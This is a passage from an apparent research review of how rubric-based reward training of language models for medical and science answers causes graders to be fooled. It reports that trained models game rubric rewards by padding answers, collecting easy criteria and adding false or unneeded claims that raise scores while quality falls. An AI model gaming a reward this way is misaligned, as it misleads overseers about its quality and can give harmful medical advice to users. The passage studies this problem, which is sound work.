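Rewording alone moves the score by one or two points, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, the unwarranted test changes the score by much less than that. A recommendation that could harm the patient did not change the reward, which the study attributes to the lack of a criterion forbidding it.

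Naming an item without saying anything about it adds 7.3 percentage points to the score (95% interval, 5.9 to 8.7). The study reproduces a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, which has 32 criteria worth 233 points. On that rubric, the gain would be 17 points, about the value of two criteria.

Deleting the key advice lowers the score by about 2 of those 233 points. The rubric may well have a criterion for this omission, so the small loss probably reflects the low weight of one criterion among thirty more than what the grader noticed. Even so, an answer that loses its main recommendation and gains a medical term scores about six points higher.

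The result for the unwarranted test is quite different with the single mark, which falls by 4.5 points. The answers, the criteria and the training grader are the same as in the first column, and only the form of the reply has changed. So the grader seems able to notice at least some of these bad recommendations, but it has no way to lower the score for them in a list of true-or-false values. Part of the fall may be a reaction to irrelevant text, because naming only the topic, which is harmless, lowered the mark by 1.7 points under the same design. That would leave a little under three points for the bad recommendation itself. The 4.5-point fall is also an average. If each step on the ten-step scale is worth ten points, it would mean that fewer than half of the answers lost a step, assuming that none lost more than one.

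The extra criterion produces a similar fall, but the grader was mostly penalizing additions, whether or not they were wrong. The criterion carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and the grader applied it loosely, marking it as not met for 54.0% of the original answers. That figure rose to 80.5% when the researchers inserted a mildly inappropriate recommendation, but it rose to 81.7% when they added only terms from the rubric, with no bad advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, reviewed a sample of the failures among answers with only added detail and judged 67.3% of them unwarranted.

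The experiment also used a training grader from only one model family, and the error it studied, an unwarranted test, is an unsafe recommendation rather than a false statement. Farrow and colleagues planted false statements in answers, and their grader's scores did not separate the altered answers from the originals either. The two experiments used different graders and different errors, and both indicate that a reward based on a list of criteria misses errors outside the list.

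### What a better grader repairs

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps they collected the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject and looked for criteria that the training grader had newly credited, meaning that it marked them as met now and had not done so at the previous check. Then they asked how many of these credits the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected:

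$$\text{share rejected} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose an early answer to the mother gets credit only for the first two criteria of the fever rubric, and a later one also gets credit for advising drinks (4 points) and for listing three warning signs (6 points). If the later answer lists only two signs and all three panel models reject that credit, then 6 of the 10 newly gained points, or 60%, were wrongly awarded. A credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject it, so the measure probably understates the errors.

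| Training grader | Agreement with the panel on the base model's answers (medical / science) | Share of new credits rejected, medical | Share of new credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's grading looked tolerable on the base model's answers, but its mistakes mattered much more during training. A wrongly credited criterion earns the same reward as one that is met, so the model learns to produce whatever earns credit. By the end of the medical run, the panel rejected about two thirds of the model's apparent new gains at each check. Larger models did not avoid the problem: for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

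The model trained with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored higher on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 assigning the scores. It reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Each configuration had only one training run, but the gap is clear. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a later study, found something similar with other models. Before training, a model from the same family as the training grader passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of physician-written criteria. After training, this happened on 44 to 46% of them.

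A better grader reduces grader errors a good deal but does not catch the overdose. The training grader and the panel mark the same criteria and add them up in the same way, so comparing their scores cannot reveal problems that the rubric leaves out. A grader that never made a mistake would bring the share of rejected credits down to zero and still give the overdose answer a score of 1.0.

Two comparisons of graders with human experts also cover only the rubric criteria, so they do not measure whether a grader notices other errors. Mahmoud and colleagues use macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and on fails and has a maximum of 100. They report that the panel models and GPT-OSS-120B score between 79.4 and 81.3 against experts' marks, and that GPT-4o-mini scores 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares its main judge with HealthBench's physicians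 and reports a score of 0.62, while the average physician scores 0.65.

A grader with more medical knowledge should be better at applying catch-all accuracy criteria and at noticing when a sentence contradicts a required statement, but the catch-all criteria carry little weight in RubricHub. In the medical run with the strong grader, frontier models mostly preferred the trained model's answers when they saw the rubric and the base model's answers when they didn't.

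### Asking the grader to look for false claims

To catch an error that no criterion names, a grader must be told to look for it and know enough to recognize it. The instruction is easy to write. Mahmoud and colleagues give their judges without a rubric a scale for factual correctness, where 7 means no detectable error, 5 means one or two minor errors, and 1 means five or more false or invented claims. They tell the judge to count false claims and invented references, and to score a long answer with several wrong items below a shorter, accurate one. With these instructions, a judge that recognizes the overdose can mark it down.

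Recognizing a false claim is harder. To choose a training grader, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five candidates in *Eat Your Precision*. They took 40 answers by a 7-billion-parameter base model to medical prompts from RubricHub and split them into units of about one sentence. Each candidate judged whether each unit was factually correct, and one false claim was enough to fail the whole unit. The reference was the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the correlation between each candidate's judgments and the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, and the correlation for the ordinary task of marking criteria.

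| Candidate grader | Marking rubric criteria | Judging factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.591 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 | 0.579 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.719 | 0.703 |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sentences are false and that each candidate grader flags 100. The best candidate, with a correlation of 0.70, would catch about 73 of the false sentences and wrongly flag 27 true ones, which would make it useful. The worst, with a correlation of 0.35, would catch about 42 and wrongly flag 58, so most of its flags would be wrong.

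The two gpt-oss models are nearly equal at marking criteria, but far apart at judging facts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found them close at marking medical criteria, with 90.4% agreement with the panel for the smaller model and 92.1% for the larger one. Researchers usually choose a grader by testing it on rubric marks, so they can end up with a model that is poor at spotting false claims. Checking a criterion mostly takes reading skill, and a smaller model may have enough of that but less of the factual knowledge needed to check a claim.

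The evidence is thin, though. It covers only forty answers, all from a model that had not yet gone through rubric training, so the mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a trained model's. The reference verdicts also come from language models, so a false claim that all three judged true would count as correct. No physician checked the sentences, and the correlations do not show which errors the candidates missed. An invented trial may be much harder to catch than a wrong dose, since a grader without a search tool can't look it up.

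Ryu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best of the five, to train several models. In one run they tried the simplest remedy, which was to add two general criteria to every rubric: every part of the answer must be necessary, and every claim must be correct. This barely affected accuracy. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, rated the factual correctness of the resulting answers 3.76 out of 7, compared with 3.77 for ordinary rubric training and 4.90 for the base model.

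The grader's limited knowledge may be part of the reason, and the form of the criterion probably is too. The grader gives one true or false for the whole answer, so an answer with one false sentence fails just as an answer with ten does. If all 16 answers in a group contain at least one false claim and the grader finds one in each, they all lose the same points and the criterion has no effect on training. A grader that marks every sentence separately, as the five candidates did in the test, can at least distinguish an answer with one false claim from an answer with ten.

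## Do errors outside the rubric become more common during training?

Rubric training makes a small model's answers longer, and the longer answers contain more false claims, though the share of claims that are false seems to stay about the same. The evidence comes mainly from Mahmoud and colleagues. Two later studies used other measures and also found that answers got worse in ways the rubric score did not reflect. All three studies used language models as judges and tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

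### Counting errors, dividing them and rating them

Errors can become more common in three senses. An answer can contain more false claims, a larger share of its claims can be false, or a judge can rate it as less correct. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose a small model answers the mother's question about her son's fever before and after training. The numbers below are invented, except that the answer grows by about as much as in the run described in the next subsection.

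| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 20 | 55 |
| False claims | 2 | 5 |
| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 9% |
| Rating for factual correctness (1 to 7) | 5 | 1 |

The number of false claims rises from two to five, their share falls slightly, and the rating falls sharply. The mother is worse off with the later answer because she reads all of it and could act on any of the false claims. Someone who read only one sentence at random would be slightly safer with the later answer.

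Researchers get the number and share of false claims by claim extraction, in which a language model splits the answer into separate factual claims and a model then decides whether each is true. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a study of hallucination in long answers, describes established versions of this method that check each claim against evidence or reference documents. Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted claims, but their paper does not reproduce the prompt, so it is hard to tell how strict their check was.

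The rating comes from rubric-free judging, in which a judge reads the question and two unlabelled answers, one from the base model and one from the trained model. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and then gives an overall score. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the answer that comes first. The factual correctness scale is based on the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same share of false claims gets a lower rating. A fall in this rating is therefore evidence that the number of errors rose, but only weak evidence that the share of false claims did.

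Researchers can also score the answers against criteria that were not used in training. These held-out criteria show whether a gain on the training rubrics carries over to what other people consider important. But they detect only the faults they cover, so they measure false claims only if at least one criterion checks for them.

None of these measures separates errors outside the rubric from errors that a criterion covers, because a count of false claims includes both. Rubric scores can partly separate them. If false claims increase while the model meets the criteria about mistakes as often as before, most of the additional errors probably lie outside the rubric.

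### The same judges with and without the rubric

The most detailed comparison covers the medical run with the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues collected answers to 500 test prompts from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from the final trained model. The three models in their reference panel then judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it.

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The next table covers the 432 prompts on which a majority of the judges picked a winner both times.

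| | Without the rubric: base model wins | Without the rubric: trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric: base model wins** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric: trained model wins** | 304 | 69 |

On 304 of these prompts (70.4%), the judges chose the trained model when they had the rubric and the base model when they didn't. The result is similar when all three judges have to agree, with reversals on 195 of 255 prompts. The training grader's mistakes cannot explain this, since the judges were stronger models that applied the rubric themselves.

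The ratings show where the trained answers gained and lost. The last column gives the change when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
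| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Conciseness fell by far the most, as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Many of the judges' verdicts for the base model may therefore reflect a preference for shorter answers, and the 78.4% does not mean that the trained model made more errors on 78.4% of prompts. The fall of 0.85 in factual correctness is the relevant figure for errors. The fall was 1.11 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 0.88 with GPT-5.4 and 0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6.

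Taken literally, the scale would mean that the trained model makes roughly one more error per answer than the base model. The base model's average of 4.85 is close to 5, the rating for one or two errors, and the trained model's 4.00 is halfway between that and 3, the rating for three or four. The answers had become 2.8 times as long, so if errors had grown in proportion, one or two would have become four or five and the rating would have fallen to about 2. On this reading, the added text had, if anything, fewer errors for its length than the original text. But the calculation is rough, because judges probably don't count as exactly as the scale requires, and they may miss more errors in a long answer than in a short one.

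The same pattern appears in a weaker form on HealthBench, where the model's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 718 conversations. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 487 of these (68%), and without it they preferred the base model on 407 (57%). They reversed their preference on 237 (33%). So the judges saw the trade-off between completeness and the other qualities as nearly even on these questions. Factual correctness still fell, by half as much as on RubricHub.

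### Which criteria the trained model met more often

Mahmoud and colleagues also broke down the change in rubric marks by type of criterion. The table gives the share of each category's weight that the model earned on RubricHub, and the change on HealthBench in percentage points.

| What the criterion checks | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | +8.6 |
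| Several named items | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | +10.7 |
| A specific statement | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | +8.6 |
| A safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | +10.8 |
| Style and communication | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | +1.2 |
| **All presence-based** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** | **+8.7** |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| A constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | −4.5 |
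| **All absence-based** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** | **−0.3** |

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, gained the most. Specific statements, which carry about half of the weight in RubricHub, gained much less than mentions of a topic. The model also broke constraints more often, so some of the errors that became more common were covered by the rubric. Constraints carry only 5% of the weight, so a model that breaks a few more of them loses little reward.

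The verified-correctness row points the other way. These criteria test whether the answer is free of false statements, and the trained model met them slightly more often on both test sets, although the judges without a rubric rated its answers as less correct. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the criteria are all-or-nothing. The base model already failed nearly two thirds of the weight in this category, so further errors in those answers could not lower the mark. That explains why the mark didn't fall, but not why it rose slightly. A grader that works through 26 criteria in one call may also check less carefully for false claims than a judge told to count them. The criteria that should have detected an increase in errors did not, which fits the view that most of the additional errors lie outside what the rubric effectively checks.

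### More claims, and about the same share of them false

As training went on, answers contained more factual claims and also more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the increase was correlated with higher rubric marks, using answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

A simple correlation between coverage and errors over all these answers would be misleading, because easy questions get both higher coverage and fewer errors. Suppose an easy question gets an answer with coverage of 0.6 and one false claim early in training, and later an answer with 0.7 and two false claims. A hard question gets 0.2 and four false claims, then 0.3 and five. Coverage and errors rise together for both questions, but across the four answers, higher coverage goes with fewer errors. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this problem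 by subtracting each prompt's average from its values, which leaves how the answers to the same question changed during training.

| Criteria met | All claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based, RubricHub | +0.439 | +0.204 | −0.008 |
| Absence-based, RubricHub | +0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |
| Presence-based, HealthBench | +0.166 | +0.071 | −0.013 |
| Absence-based, HealthBench | +0.020 | −0.053 | −0.082 |

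Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria usually contained more claims and somewhat more false claims. The share of claims that were false showed no relation to the presence-based marks, as one would expect if the model kept adding claims about as reliable as those it already made. Answers that met more absence-based criteria had a slightly lower share of false claims, and meeting constraints accounted for most of this difference.

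Changes in presence-based marks correlate only weakly with the number of false claims (0.204), accounting for about 4% of its variation (0.204 squared). The correlation also doesn't show that pursuing those criteria caused the errors. Rubric marks rise during training, so anything else that rises over the same period will correlate with them, whatever its cause. Mahmoud and colleagues present the result as correlational for this reason.

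The near-zero correlation also doesn't prove that the share of false claims stayed constant. On HealthBench, the authors describe the error rate during training as generally non-decreasing. The safest reading is that the number of claims grew while their reliability stayed the same or perhaps fell slightly.

### Held-out physicians' criteria

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways. The first score, which published work usually reports, measures coverage of the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The second, which the researchers call appropriateness, uses HealthBench's 34 standard (or "consensus") criteria, which cover behaviors such as making emergency referrals, asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty.

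Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness ended at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1 in the three training runs, which differed only in random seed, so chance in training cannot account for a fall of this size. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs, tested on 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps and ended at 23.8.

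One test prompt is "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge marked both of the physician-written criteria that apply as not met. One requires that advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent. The other requires the answer either to ask for the details that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or to explain what to do in each likely case.

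Every sentence of that reply could be true. To meet the consensus criteria, an answer must get the decision right for the particular person and state it clearly, so a model can fail them without inventing anything. The fall to 26.0 is therefore strong evidence that rubric training can damage qualities outside the training rubric, but only indirect evidence about false claims.

How large the damage looks depends on the judge.

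| Judge | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Coverage rose 17.7 points when graded by Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training grader, but 5.5 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The loss in appropriateness was less than a third as large under Doubao-lite's grading as under DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A research group that used one model family for both training and evaluation could have dismissed the loss as a modest side effect.

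The study also tested the models on exam questions with fixed answers, which can be scored without a judge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 4B model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 and the 8B model's stayed at about 69. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, separate models trained on science rubrics gained 3.6 points (4B) and 6.9 points (8B), though the 4B result ranged from 39.4 to 48.0 across seeds. The models kept most of their knowledge, so forgetting medicine probably does not explain why their long answers got worse.

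### Precision in Eat Your Precision

Ryu and colleagues come closer to measuring the share of good content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, with the ordinary coverage reward and with several modified versions of it. GPT-5.4 then judged each sentence of the answers, and precision was the share of sentences it judged both factually correct and necessary.

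| Ordinary coverage reward | Medicine, before | Medicine, after | Science, before | Science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 22.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% | 31.4% |
| Precision | 46.6% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| Length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 2,673 | 4,453 |

In medicine, answers became nearly four times as long during training. In another test, 40 base-model answers averaged 18 sentences. At 46.6% precision, about 8 of those would be correct and necessary. If the number of sentences grew in line with length, the trained model's answers would have about 68 sentences, 17 of them correct and necessary. These would have doubled, while the other sentences would have increased from about 10 to about 51.

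Much of the rest must be repetition. In a published example about coughing and allergies, the trained model ends its answer with "Stay well! Qwen" and then repeats much the same advice several times. The drop in precision therefore overstates the growth in false claims. The separate rating for factual correctness is a better guide, and it fell from 4.90 to 3.77. That drop of 1.13 exceeds the 0.85 that Mahmoud and colleagues found, in answers that were also considerably longer. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on only 3.1% of the medical test prompts and 7.1% of HealthBench prompts.

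In one science example, the trained model adds a false claim that the answer doesn't need. The question asks for the work done by the force field F = −y**i** + x**j** on a particle that moves once around a circle. The model correctly calculates 2π, then adds a verification step claiming that the field is conservative, which would make the work around any closed path zero. It supports this claim with a potential function whose derivatives don't match the field. It then keeps 2π as its answer and explains away the contradiction. The answer would still meet a criterion requiring the value 2π, but a student who read the last steps would learn something false about conservative fields. GPT-5.4 judged the whole verification step unnecessary.

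### Medicine compared with science, dialogue and writing

Most of the results above concern medicine, where the damage appears to be largest. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same training on science prompts, and with both graders, overall answer quality fell less than in medicine.

| Run | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong grader | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
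| Science, weak grader | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong grader | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

A stronger grader roughly halved the loss in medicine and cut it by four fifths in science. But in all four runs, GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the base model's answers more often than not on factual correctness. The trained model did best in science with the stronger grader, but still won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons. Ryu and colleagues report a similar win rate for their ordinary reward on science prompts from RubricHub (38.6%), but only 16.1% on ResearchQA, a separate set of scholarly questions.

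*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate 4B models for four domains and had two judges compare their answers with the base model's without seeing a rubric. The table shows the share of decided comparisons that the base model won, averaged over three seeds. It also shows the change in a score based on four general criteria: the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, omits repetition and useless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

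| Domain | Base model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change in score on the four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, both judges strongly preferred the trained model. This result mainly shows that rubric training can improve answers overall. It is weak evidence about errors, because creative and practical writing contains fewer factual claims.

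The two judges gave opposite verdicts on the science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs and the base model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model in 151 and the trained model in 15. The remaining pairs had no clear winner. The trained model's science answers were more complete but much more repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave completeness more weight than length. When it graded the same answers only on the repetition criterion, it passed almost none of the trained model's answers and 35 to 42% of the base model's.

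The medical and science prompts also had different kinds of rubrics. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while rubrics in the other domains had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. The authors note that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

### How much the result depends on the judges

The judges' instructions also affect the verdict. The rubric-free prompt used by Mahmoud and colleagues favours short, accurate answers over long ones with several mistakes. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but the trained model's answers are longer and contain more mistakes than the base model's, so the prompt makes a verdict for the base model more likely.

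Ryu and colleagues used this prompt for their main results and then tried another from an earlier study. One of their models, trained with a modified reward, won 20.7% of its comparisons with the base model on the medical test set under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. They did not report the second prompt's results for the ordinary coverage reward, because those models had already done badly. It is therefore unclear how much the 3.1% win rate depends on the prompt's wording. The ratings for factual correctness are probably less sensitive to wording than overall preferences, since they refer to a number of errors, but nobody has tested that.

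In all of these studies, language models rather than physicians or scientists extracted the claims and decided which were false. These models may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answers. If they miss errors at the same rate before and after training, the trend would still be right, but the totals would be too low. If they miss a larger share of errors in long answers, the increase is larger than reported. They could also exaggerate the increase, for instance by counting vague or oddly phrased filler as false.

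Repeated training runs are also scarce. Mahmoud and colleagues had one run for each combination of grader and subject, and Ryu and colleagues report a single figure per reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three seeds, and its main result held in all of them, but it did not count false claims. Three research groups, using different graders and two families of small models, found that quality fell, so an accident of one run is an unlikely explanation for the fall. But the finding that the share of false claims stayed flat is based on only one run.

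### Larger models, physicians' criteria and contrary results

Larger models might make fewer errors as their answers get longer, because they know more, but no study seems to have counted false claims during rubric training for a model above 7 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their larger models only with the weak grader, and the results they report for these models cover grader errors, not claims outside the rubric. RubricHub reports only a coverage score for its 14-billion-parameter model.

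Criteria written by experts might also help, since physicians give more weight to mistakes than the models that wrote RubricHub's criteria do. For training, *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from HealthBench's physician-written criteria, which carry positive and negative points, and it tests on the benchmark's hard subset. *RubricsTree* (2026), a system for evaluating health assistants, trains and tests on the HealthBench conversations that have consensus criteria, but uses its own library of rubrics for the reward. Both report HealthBench scores, which are also rubric scores, so an improvement would not show whether errors outside the criteria increased.

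*ClinAlign* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that training on model-drafted rubrics led to higher scores when doctors had edited the rubrics first, with the largest gains on HealthBench and on Arena-Hard-v2, a general dialogue benchmark. The study reports that the edits also made advice about when to seek urgent care more consistent and reduced reward hacking through vague criteria. Vague criteria can lead to grader errors, which clearer wording can fix. The benchmark gains don't show whether the doctors' edits also reduced false claims that no criterion mentions.

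The clearest contrary result comes from mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Some contain a "miracle step", a jump to the right answer without a valid argument. Training with rubric rewards reduced the number of these solutions from 175 to 50, or by 71%. Solutions that ignored the conditions for applying an operation fell from 232 to 113, and those that relied on unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167. Answers became longer during the same training, so longer answers do not necessarily contain more errors of every kind.

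Unlike the medical rubrics, the mathematical ones grade the reasoning itself, so a faulty step can lower the reward, and the final answer can still serve as a check. This difference probably matters here, since the errors that became rarer were ones the reward could detect. Even so, outcome irrelevance, which the study treats as a minor flaw, rose from 67 cases to 118, and longer solutions were somewhat less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24).

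## Why would training against a rubric add false claims?

Under the scoring rule, an extra claim can raise an answer's reward and usually can't lower it, so a model can increase its reward by adding claims, even if some are false. The formula alone creates this incentive, but it is harder to establish whether the incentive is the main reason trained models make more false claims, and researchers disagree about it.

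### The value of one more claim

Suppose a model has nearly finished its answer to the mother whose son has a fever, and could add one more claim. With probability *p*, the claim meets a criterion that the rest of the answer doesn't meet. With probability *q*, it is false. If the criterion has weight *w* and all the weights add up to *W*, the expected change in reward is

$$\Delta r = p\,\frac{w}{W} - q\,c$$

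where *c* is the reward that the answer loses if the claim is false. A false claim that contradicts a required statement does have a cost. But if no criterion covers the falsehood, *c* is zero and the second term disappears. A claim that is almost certainly true and one that is probably false are then worth the same, as long as they are equally likely to meet a criterion. Adding claims pays until the model has no criterion left to meet or the answer reaches its length limit.

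Within a group of sampled answers, a longer one is more likely to meet an extra criterion by chance, which gives it a positive advantage even if the model never reasoned about the rubric.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria, each extra claim has a 5% chance of meeting one of them, and 10% of the model's claims are false. The answer grows from 12 claims to 33, about the same growth as in the medical run with the strong grader. The 21 extra claims meet about one more criterion, which raises the reward by about 0.04. Although the share of claims that are false stays at 10%, the expected number of false claims rises from 1.2 to 3.3, and the chance that the answer contains at least one rises from 72% to 97%.

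A catch-all criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", has less effect than one might expect. Suppose one of the 26 criteria is of this kind and carries 3.6% of the weight (the share of such criteria in RubricHub), and the grader notices every false claim. The table shows the average number of points lost and gained by adding one more claim, on a 100-point scale.

| Claims already in the answer | Chance that all of them are true | Expected cost of one more | Expected gain from one more |
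|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 28% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 33 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The correctness criterion discourages additions only while the answer is short. Once the answer is long enough that it probably contains an error, another error barely lowers its expected score, because it has probably failed the criterion already. This may partly explain why Ryu and colleagues saw no improvement in factual correctness after adding two general criteria, one of them about correctness, to every rubric.

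### Does adding text raise the reward in practice?

The derivation assumes that extra content has a fair chance of meeting a criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts in each domain and added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for. The reward rose by 22.7 points out of 100 in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The study doesn't explain why. Some of the material presumably met criteria by accident, and the grader may have given credit for the rest anyway. Because the additions were correct, the test doesn't show that false ones would also raise the reward.

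Where the added material appeared made little difference. Among additions of similar size, those at the end of a medical answer earned 41.4 points and those worked into the text earned 40.3. That comparison covers only 35 medical prompts, and the additions made answers roughly 70 to 100% longer.

A measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests why breadth helps so much. When they gave their base model the medical rubric along with the question, it scored 0.75 with the reference panel. Without the rubric it scored 0.25, and no version they trained with the weak grader scored above 0.38. Some of the difference must come from copying, because many criteria state the fact they require. But it seems that a small model often fails a criterion because it doesn't know to include the information, and does better by covering many topics when it can't see the criteria.

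Some criteria are easy to guess because they recur. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes hiding random criteria from the grader during training, points out that once a model finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion, training reinforces it at every later step, and on every prompt at once if many rubrics share the criterion. Advice to see a doctor is a likely example, and safety disclaimers gained more than any other category in the medical run.

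The derivation also predicts that answers will grow until something stops them. Ryu and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens per answer, and their average medical answer after ordinary rubric training was probably close to that limit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers could run to 8,192 tokens, with a penalty on length beyond 4,096. The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, perhaps 3,000 tokens, so most were probably too short to be penalized.

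### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

Mahmoud and colleagues blame incomplete rubrics. In the formula, *c* is zero too often, because rubric writers list what an answer should contain and rarely what it should avoid. Their evidence is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria were usually longer (a correlation of 0.525), while meeting absence-based criteria had almost no correlation with length (−0.005). They call the mechanism plausible and leave three decisive experiments to future work: changing the weights of the categories, adding criteria against particular errors, and updating rubrics as the model changes.

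They also describe the milder decline on HealthBench as consistent with that benchmark's more balanced criteria. This is doubtful, because the model trained only on RubricHub's rubrics and the judges rated its answers without a rubric, so HealthBench's criteria couldn't have affected the ratings. The benchmark's questions are a likelier reason the ratings fell less.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical analysis in which training goes wrong when the reward can't tell excellent answers from merely great ones. As a remedy, they propose rubrics written by comparing strong answers with each other. The analysis fits groups in which every answer has full marks, but it fits the medical run less well, because that model still missed 57% of the rubric weight at the end of training.

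*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to scoring answers by a weighted sum of the criteria. Because each criterion adds its points separately, an answer can make up for a missed critical item with several easy ones. Deciding whether a feverish child needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, while a reminder to drink water is easy to include. The two can carry similar weight, so a model trained on the total collects the easy points. The researchers present this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what the training algorithm will do.

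Under both explanations, adding claims raises the reward. Under the first, more criteria about errors would stop this, while under the second, combining the same criteria differently would.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the second explanation by changing other parts of the training while keeping the criteria's wording fixed. It measures appropriateness, the score on the physicians' standard HealthBench criteria, which fell by about half under ordinary rubric training. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, averaged over three training runs and judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

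| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weights revised | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Drift penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Drift penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
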